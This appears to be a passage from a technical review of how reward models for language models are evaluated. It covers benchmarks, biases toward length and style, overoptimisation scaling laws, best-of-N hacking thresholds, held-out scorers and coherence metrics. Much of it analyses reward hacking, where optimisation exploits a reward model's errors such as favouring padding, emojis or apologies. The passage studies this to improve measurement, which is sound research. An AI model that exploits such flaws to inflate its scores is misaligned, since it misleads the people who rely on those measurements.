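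With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.71 is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.93. The differences between the policies were also small. The best scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues got a higher correlation, up to 0.80, when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest this is because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. That explanation is plausible, but they tried many combinations of metric and category on the same nine results, so some of the improvement may be luck. Accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome better than accuracy on checkable answers. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark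 at the time, correlated negatively with the outcome.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base policy and one training algorithm. Several of them had also worked on the Athene models, which ranked first, but the voting was blind, so it is hard to see how this could have affected the result.

### RewardBench 2 and its successors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement for RewardBench that mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct or appropriate answer. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model with an 80% chance of scoring the good response above each bad one would succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³) if its errors were independent.

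These five parts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, and staying on topic. The sixth, called Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

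Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on following precise instructions. These figures can't be compared with the 57% to 67% in the PPE table, because most of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 contain a definite mistake, while a Chatbot Arena voter may like either of two good answers.

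Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses by one policy on seven other test sets. The models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. This is much stronger evidence than results from nine policies, but six of the seven test sets have checkable answers, so it mainly shows that reward models good at spotting errors on one benchmark also spot them on others. RewardBench 2 scores had a far weaker link with results after reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026), which tested reward models that write out their verdicts, also found only weak correlations between accuracy and training results, of 0.22 for PPE's human votes and 0.38 for RewardBench 2.

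No benchmark seems to have replaced either of these by late 2026. Wang, He and colleagues still used both in September. Newer benchmarks mostly cover areas that the older ones leave out. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions and lists others on instruction following, images, retrieved documents and agents. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-N results, but this was higher than the 0.09 for two older personalised benchmarks.

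In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the response that human voters preferred in 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of mathematics pairs, with two other categories in between, much like the results from 2024. A proprietary reward model agreed with the voters more often in every category, at 71.5% to 87.5%. The samples were small, at 120 to 376 pairs per category, but the gaps of 6 to 17 points between the two models suggest that the public models had not reached the limit set by human disagreement.

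### Policies that reward models overrate

The length baseline shows the effect of errors that favour one kind of policy. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for the same problem in real reward models. They used five reward models to score many policies' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, then compared the average scores with the policies' Chatbot Arena ratings. The correlation was strongly positive for all five, so average reward is informative about which policies people prefer. But some policies scored far higher than their Arena ratings would suggest. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that outside researchers had trained further on preference data, scored above much stronger models on some of the reward models.

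To measure the mismatch, the researchers compare two estimates of how often a policy O beats a reference policy R. Chatbot Arena ratings predict a win rate of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of R − rating of O) / 400)),

and the reward model predicts

P̂ = mean of σ(score of O − score of R).

The Mismatch Degree is the gap between them, divided by the largest gap possible:

Mismatch Degree = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

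If R's rating is 70 points higher than O's, for example, O should win 40% of comparisons. A reward model that predicts that O will win 80% has a Mismatch Degree of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Average reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when the rewards are accurate, but this measure avoids that problem because P̂ is an expected win rate.

The correction starts by finding a constant Δ that makes the two predictions match when added to all of O's scores. In the example, if O led by the same amount on every prompt, the lead would be 1.39 points and Δ would be −1.79. The researchers then had O and R answer 20,000 prompts, used the shifted scores to decide the winner of each pair of responses, and trained the reward model further on these pairs.

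With GPT-4o-mini as the reference, the Mismatch Degree for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. The reward model with the largest mismatch, a Skywork model, gained the most from the correction. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors, and from 69.9% to 71.5% overall. Training on the same pairs without the correction raised overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the overall gain came from the correction. Across all five reward models, overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.74 points. The model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse, and for another the uncorrected pairs worked just as well.

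After the correction, the Skywork model's predicted win rates were also closer to the Chatbot Arena ratings for two policies that had not been used in the correction. A policy trained with the corrected model followed instructions slightly better than one trained with the original (74.5% against 72.3% on the most lenient measure).

The method treats Chatbot Arena ratings as ground truth, although they reflect its users' tastes and the prompts they write. Zhu and colleagues found that the mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in ability, since a policy can be better at some kinds of question than its overall rating suggests.

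### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreement arises because the responses are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward-model scores with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, and found weaker correlations when the answers were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed about them. Other errors follow a pattern, and those can distort a ranking.

Length is the best-measured of these patterns. PPE reports accuracy separately for comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response:

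| Scorer | All pairs | Pairs the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 45.8% |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 52.7% |

Starling-RM-34B was less accurate than chance on pairs where the shorter response won, while Nemotron-340B was slightly more accurate on them than overall. A drop in accuracy on these pairs doesn't prove bias, because longer responses won more often. Even a good scorer might reasonably use length as weak evidence of quality, and it would then make more of its mistakes on pairs where the shorter response won.

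Formatting and style also affect reward scores. RM-Bench presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate versions. The uncorrected Skywork model that Zhu and colleagues tested picked the right response 88.4% of the time when the right response had the more elaborate style, but 47.5% of the time when the wrong response did. In the pairs used for CHARM, responses with emojis were chosen 2.38 times as often as they were rejected, and those with bold text 1.25 times as often. After the correction, these ratios fell to 0.61 and 0.87.

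Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that CHARM corrects stylistic preferences without anyone having to list them. But the change follows partly from the method, because shifting the scores turns many of one policy's wins into losses. Anything that policy does often, good or bad, will then appear less often among the chosen responses. A ratio as low as 0.61 may mean that the corrected labels penalise emojis. The ratio for length hardly changed, from 1.05 to 1.06.

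A policy's training can also lead reward models to overrate it. Relative to GPT-4o-mini, the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it had a Mismatch Degree of 0.16 with the Skywork reward model, while the version with further preference training had one of 0.64. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 policies in the AlpacaEval collection, the top 60 included many small models with this kind of training. They suspect that the policies and reward models share training methods or datasets. If so, a policy can learn to score highly on a reward model that wasn't used to train it, because both learned from similar preferences. That would make it harder to separate ordinary responses from optimised ones.

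A reward model's training data affects what it can recognise. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference pairs. One collection helped more with safety and staying on topic, the other with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every base model. Careful data selection can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. It beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven benchmarks.

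The language model that a reward model is built on also matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models in mathematics, which fits Qwen's own strength in the subject.

### Correcting for length after training

CHARM retrains the reward model, but a researcher can also adjust the scores afterwards. Zhu and colleagues cite a method by Huang and colleagues that adjusts for length. The basic idea is to estimate how reward changes with length over many responses, then subtract the part that length predicts. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words. A 300-word response that scored 3.0 would drop to 1.5, and a 150-word response that scored 2.5 would drop to 1.75, which reverses their order.

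Like the length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2, this correction doesn't separate padding from useful detail. In PPE, choosing by length alone matched human votes about 60% of the time, so removing the whole effect of length could make a reward model agree less with people. Whether removing it is an improvement depends on whether we want to predict what users choose or to reward quality apart from length. When Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with Arena scores adjusted for style, measures based on human votes predicted the trained policies' scores slightly less well, while those based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

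### When reward models agree with one another

Researchers often have no human votes for a new set of responses. They can check one reward model against others instead, but two models may agree just because they share a base model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had a range of reward models score one-word answers to a question about what the greatest thing ever is. The correlations between their rankings were all positive but varied widely. The paper also found that reward models appear to inherit particular biases from their base models.

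In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to check a new kind of reward. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a list of specific behaviours, such as overstating certainty. A language model scores each response on 89 of these, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers built three versions, using Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and compared them with five conventional reward models on responses to harmful requests.

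The Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with the conventional reward models about as well as the conventional models agreed with one another. The GPT-OSS version agreed with them less, with Spearman correlations of only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other tasks, which covered political questions, flattery and discrimination.

This comparison doesn't show that the GPT-OSS version is the worst of the three. Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't necessarily desirable, because models trained on preference data can reward faults such as telling users what they want to hear. In another experiment, they added gender bias to the preference labels, and conventional reward models trained on those labels largely reproduced it. Several such models would agree with one another and all be wrong. Three of the five conventional models in the comparison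 also come from the same Skywork series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent models.

An experiment by Gehrmann can be used to estimate how many errors two models share. Several language models judged whether a summary was supported by its source article, and each matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same answer on 89% of summaries, although human annotators agreed with one another on only 73%. Given these rates, both models must have contradicted the human label on more than 20% of the summaries, compared with at most 9% if their errors had been independent. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the high agreement clearly doesn't mean that the models were right 89% of the time.

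### Validating a reward model as a metric

Gehrmann argues that researchers should validate reward models as carefully as evaluation metrics, because the two do the same job. Researchers in each field have largely ignored the other, with fewer than 10% of their citations going to it. For example, a paper introducing a reward-model benchmark for translation concluded that hard cases called for more sophisticated mechanisms, but it had not tested any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested one that was three years old and had only 550 million parameters. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

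Research on translation metrics has long separated segment-level validation, which tests whether a metric orders individual outputs correctly, from system-level validation, which tests whether it ranks whole systems correctly. Gehrmann argues that the validation should match how the metric is used. DPO learns from pairs of responses, so a reward model that labels those pairs needs segment-level validation. The PPE results support this, since pair accuracy, unlike ranking ability, was related to the quality of the trained policies. By the same reasoning, using average reward to show that one policy is better than another requires system-level evidence, not just high pair accuracy.

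Gehrmann also wants benchmarks to test calibration by checking whether people prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the score gap predicts. A reward model could order every pair correctly and still fail this test, and its average reward would then not equal the average log-odds of winning. Gehrmann criticises RewardBench 2 for reporting only accuracy and calls this closer to a system-level test. That label seems wrong, because the benchmark compares individual responses to the same prompt. But the criticism is largely fair, because only the Ties part considers the size of score differences and the other five parts ignore it.

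A public benchmark may still be the wrong test for a particular product. Gehrmann points out that a reward model also encodes an organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse, and two organisations can reasonably want different scores for the same response. A reward model for a children's homework assistant could do badly on a general benchmark and still suit its users. Showing this would require comparisons judged by those users or by people who know the product's rules.

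## What happens when a model is optimised against the reward that scores it

Most of the responses compared in the previous section had not been selected for their reward scores. Selecting for high scores makes a reward model's errors matter more, because the responses it overrates are more likely to be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

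### How selection collects errors

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The second and third columns of this table show the average result of best-of-N.

| N | Score | True quality | Score, with a rare flaw | True quality, with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
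| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.37 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.00 | −1.00 |

Without the flaw, half of every gain in score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is

expected quality of a response with score s = s × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

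If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, only a fifth of the gain would be real. But noise of this kind can't make the responses worse, however large N becomes. True quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so there must be another cause. They mainly suspect that the responses were unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

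The last two columns add a flaw of this sort. One response in 100 contains something that the reward model has wrongly learned to reward, which gives it a score of 8 and a true quality of −1. With four draws, the flaw rarely turns up. With 100 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one response has it, and when that happens best-of-N always picks a flawed response. As the number of draws grows, the score keeps rising, while true quality peaks and then drops below that of an unselected response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

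### Gold reward models

In an early case, Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarisation model increasingly hard against their reward model. The share of people the reward model predicted would prefer the new summaries kept rising, but actual human preference rose at first and then fell.

Tracing such a curve in detail takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, they calculated the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and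 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. In an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 draws, with a gain of 1 point. At 60,000 draws the gain is down to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions in a new experiment up to N = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

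Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

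*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape for DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The newest study of this kind asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. In their theory, the gain in true reward can't exceed

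σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so twice as much data would justify about twice as many draws.

The gain from those extra draws is small. As the number of comparisons, M, rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The highest gold score that each proxy reached closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571), so slow growth is better established than its exact form. Growth was still slow when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

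In all these gold-model experiments, a reward model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they want, and that two reward models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. The curves could therefore make optimisation look safer than it is.

### Stronger steering, higher reward, worse answers

Wang and colleagues show the same pattern in decoding-time alignment. They ran ARGS with Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts at reward strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4 compared 300 of those responses with the base policy's.

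No reward hacking appeared at a steering strength of 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but the win-tie rate fell below 40%. Since that rate counts ties as successes, GPT-4 must have preferred the unsteered response on more than 60% of prompts. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is under 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Choosing the strength by average reward alone would have led to one of the worst settings by win-tie rate.

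Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking and distinguish it from over-steering, in which the text degenerates and the reward falls too. Researchers can detect over-steering from the reward score alone, as when Khanov and colleagues raised w too far, but they can detect reward hacking only by comparing the score with another measure. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues chose the reward strength that worked best before either problem set in.

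They also repeated the sweep with the reward for each token capped at 5, or at 2 in a stricter version. The caps lowered the average reward but gave higher win-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the larger strengths. With the cap at 2, no reward hacking appeared at any strength they tried.

Capping the reward helps because ARGS adds the reward, multiplied by the reward strength, to the base model's score for each token. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the strength is 1.5, the reward can close a gap of at most 3 points between two tokens' base-model scores. A token that is very unlikely under the base model therefore can't overtake a likely one, however much the reward model overrates it. In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most proportional to B times the reward strength.

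A cap also erases differences among good responses. In tests on Reddit questions, Wang and colleagues applied a cap to controlled decoding, a method that trains a small model to predict the final reward from unfinished text. The average reward dropped from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the base policy's 2.95. With ARGS, the average rose from 3.26 to 3.29. These scores come from the same reward model that steered the decoding, so we can't tell from the drop whether the responses got worse.

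Wang and colleagues' method passes each reward through an S-shaped curve from 0 to B, centred on a threshold that they calculate for each prompt. Responses well above the threshold get almost B, and those well below it get almost 0. The method's win-tie rate averaged 66.8% over six comparisons with the same decoding methods using unshaped rewards. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking did not cause the gains. This is reasonable evidence, but the win-tie rate counts ties in the method's favour, so if GPT-4 rated 34% of prompts as ties, the two sides would have won about equally often.

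### The test with a second reward model

Wang and colleagues steered with one reward model and scored with another to check that the gains weren't specific to one reward model. Skywork-Llama, Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM-13B are public reward models.

| Method | Steering model | Scoring model | Unshaped reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
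| Controlled decoding | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| ARGS | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The shaped reward beat the unshaped one each time, so its advantage isn't just an artefact of the steering model's scores. But the test leaves out the base policy, so it can't show whether either kind of steering was better than none. In the sweep, the reward hacking appeared in the comparison with the base policy.

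The gain was smaller in the last row (0.06) than in the middle one (0.31). Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a policy steered towards one reward model's preferences gains less on a model with different ones. To measure how much the reward models disagree, they had each one rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and chose the same best response only 19.7% of the time. For UltraRM and Skywork-Llama, the figures were 31.0% and 35.7%. The explanation may be right, but the two gains can't support it, because they are on different scales (one from Skywork-Llama and one from UltraRM) and come from different decoding methods.

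Two reward models scoring at random would disagree on 50% of pairs and pick the same best response 10% of the time. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen were closer to chance than to full agreement, even on ordinary, unoptimised responses.

### Finding the point where best-of-N starts to hurt

If true quality rises and then falls, a developer would like to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold and show how to estimate it. As in InfAlign, they replace each score with its rank u among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the true quality of a response at rank u, the average quality of best-of-N is

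f(N) = ∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that q(u) = u − u^100. Quality then rises with the score almost all the way up, and collapses among the top few percent. The integral works out as N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100):

| N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The threshold is N = 10. At N = 100, best-of-N responses are no better than unselected ones, even though they would win 99% of comparisons by the reward model's scores.

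HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the N at which the slope of f is zero. It doesn't need access to the language model, but it does need true-quality scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The accuracy of N depends on the accuracy of these scores. If the judge overrates padded responses as the reward model does, N will be too high.

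They also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This is too broad. For example, if q(u) were u − u^100 + u^10,000, the very highest-scoring responses would be good again, and average quality would reach 0.82 at N = 10, fall to 0.18 at N = 1,000 and recover to 0.91 at N = 100,000. The claim holds if quality changes direction only once as the score rises, which seems a fair description of most reward hacking.

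In their more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on labels from a gold model and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With some proxies, quality rose and then fell, and stopping at the threshold avoided the decline. Others matched the gold model so poorly that it was best not to select at all. They also tested a softer version of best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability that grows with its score. With well-chosen settings, this version reached the peak quality without the later decline.

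Much stronger reward models can have a threshold too. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest published average on RewardBench 2, to choose among 2 to 48 answers to difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. As the number of answers grew, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. Selection past the peak may still be better than no selection. In the same paper's main test, best-of-64 answered 52.5% of questions correctly, against 44.1% for the base model.

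### When a self-scored win rate hides the damage

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, contrast win rate with regret, the amount by which a policy's average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. As N grows, best-of-N's win rate against the base model approaches 100%, but its regret can also grow, in the worst case roughly as the square root of N. This win rate is scored by the same reward model that picks the responses, so it is the N/(N + 1) from earlier and doesn't measure quality. The argument isn't an objection to win rates from an independent judge, and it doesn't contradict Sriraman and Block, who count wins by true reward.

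Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before choosing the highest, mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The noise also limits how far selection can exploit errors in the scores. In the extreme case, scores differ only through normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the added noise has a scale of 1, the noisy method's self-scored win rate levels off at 76% as N grows, and the average error of the chosen response levels off at 1 point. Both keep rising for ordinary best-of-N. Ranking the methods by self-scored win rate would therefore put ordinary best-of-N first even though it is more error-prone, while a perfect judge would give each method 50%.

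### Does a more accurate reward model prevent it?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts how well a policy turns out. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and let every model in turn play the gold standard for the other nine. For each pairing they calculated

(gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy) / (gain from optimising against the gold model).

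The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if errors were pure, normally distributed noise. They solved their equations numerically, but the equations simplify to

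real share of a gain in score = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Real share of a gain in score |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, so a reward model that matches 65% of noisy human votes may well be better than the first row implies.

The experiments did not always follow this relationship. With one model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as N rose. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Such differences are possible because accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model gets wrong, not which responses it overrates. In the example at the start of this section, the reward model without the flaw orders 75.0% of pairs correctly, and the one with the flaw 73.8%. That difference would look small on an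 ordinary benchmark, yet at N = 1,000 the first model produces a gain of 2.29 points and the second a loss of 1.

A reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test pairs compared one of the best responses with a middling one, and the outcome of best-of-N when they compared a middling response with a poor one. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly. Calibration error barely correlated with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO), so good calibration evidently doesn't show that a reward model can withstand optimisation.

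Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of optimised policies. They recommend test pairs that differ as little as possible except in correctness, several comparisons per prompt, and responses from many different models. However, benchmarks that tracked the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so they suggest using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the goal.

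### What the remedies do to the measurement

The simplest safeguard is a held-out reward model, which scores the outputs but is not the reward model being optimised against. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two models' scores as the degree of overoptimisation. But the two models may share some errors.

The first example in this section can show how much this matters. Keep the variance of quality and of error at 1, but suppose that half of the error variance is common to all reward models and the other half is peculiar to each. For best-of-16, the averages are:

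| Steering | Scoring | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The same model | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| One model | A held-out model | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Average of five models | The same average | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Average of five models | A held-out model | 2.09 | 1.40 |

When only one model steers the optimisation, scoring with a held-out model removes only half of the exaggeration. The gap between the steering and held-out models' scores (0.62) reflects only the errors that the two models don't share.

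The last two rows show the effect of an ensemble. Averaging five models cancels most of their separate errors, so the responses improve. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for this approach, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Averaging doesn't remove the errors the models share, and selection now favours those errors more heavily. The held-out score overstates the true gain by 0.70, up from 0.62, even though the gap between the steering score and the held-out score shrinks to 0.14, which looks reassuring. An ensemble therefore makes a held-out reward model less useful as a check. It also takes more compute to run and leaves fewer models for evaluation.

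A fall in a held-out score or a win rate is stronger evidence than a rise, because errors shared with the steering model can easily produce a rise. Such errors don't readily explain why GPT-4 judged the responses in Wang and colleagues' sweep less favourably as the reward increased. For the same reason, a held-out scorer is better if it differs from the steering model in its data, its base model and preferably its type. A scorer also stops being held out once researchers use it to choose N, the reward strength or the best training run, because they are then selecting for its errors too.

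Applying the logistic function to each response's lead over a reference response bounds the reward and turns its average into an expected win rate. Some researchers instead use the logarithm of the predicted win probability, which penalises poor responses heavily and gives little credit for improving good ones. Going from 3 points below the reference to level with it raises the reward by 2.36, while going from 3 points above to 6 above raises it by 0.05. A policy therefore gains little from pursuing very high scores, and a handful of them can't dominate the average. Bounded and raw averages aren't comparable, so a fair test of two policies has to score both on the same scale.

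Bounding the reward doesn't correct mistakes in how it ranks responses. A logistic curve preserves the ranking, so best-of-N picks the same response and gets no protection. A hard cap changes the choice because it creates ties among the top scores, which have to be broken some other way.

To correct the order, researchers need new comparisons of the responses that the optimised policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had verified. Because each round has its own reward model, average scores from different rounds are comparable only if one reward model scores all the responses.

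## How coherence is measured, and whether the measures match human readers

Most coherence scores don't use preference data, so they might detect faults that a reward model has learned not to penalize. But researchers use "coherence" for at least six different measurements. Some compare the response with the prompt, others use only the response, and they can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

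### Six measurements with one name

In the ARGS experiments, Khanov and colleagues measured coherence with SimCSE, an embedding model from 2021 that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If u is the embedding of the prompt and v that of the response, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

prompt similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

The score rises when the response stays close to the prompt's subject and wording, and falls when the response adds new material, even if the user asked for it.

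Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, introduced a measure based on likelihood. An outside language model, often OPT-2.7B, reads the prompt x and gives a probability to each of the n tokens in the response y. The score is the average of the logarithms:

likelihood coherence = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)].

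The highest possible score is 0. A score of −0.58 corresponds to a typical token probability of 56%, and a score of −2.88 to 6%. Text scores high when it is predictable, either because it follows from the prompt or because it repeats itself. Rare names and surprising facts lower the score. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is e raised to the negative of this average, usually calculated without the prompt, so predictable text has low perplexity.

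*Adaptive Blockwise Search* leaves out the prompt and compares the embeddings s₁ to sₘ of a response's m sentences, each with the next:

adjacent-sentence similarity = (1/(m − 1)) × [cos(s₁, s₂) + cos(s₂, s₃) + … + cos(sₘ₋₁, sₘ)].

A response that keeps to one subject scores high, even if that subject is the wrong one, while a list of separate points scores lower, even though the user may have wanted a list.

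TF-IDF overlap is an older way to compare a response with its prompt. It gives each word a weight,

weight = (count in the text) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word),

and takes the cosine between the two lists of weights. Shared rare words raise the score most. Synonyms don't count as matches, and word order has no effect.

A judge can also rate coherence directly. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rate passages from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality. They also adapted G-Eval, which averages the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and used a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's instructions and biases affect which features of a passage raise its rating. Both judges in this study saw only the passage, but a judge of chatbot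 responses can also read the prompt.

Finally, a model can learn to predict human ratings of coherence. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, released in 2023, people rated responses to instructions on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. The dataset defines coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. Since correctness has its own rating, a clear and consistent response can score high on coherence and still be false. One way to train the model is to minimise (predicted rating − human rating)², averaged over the responses.

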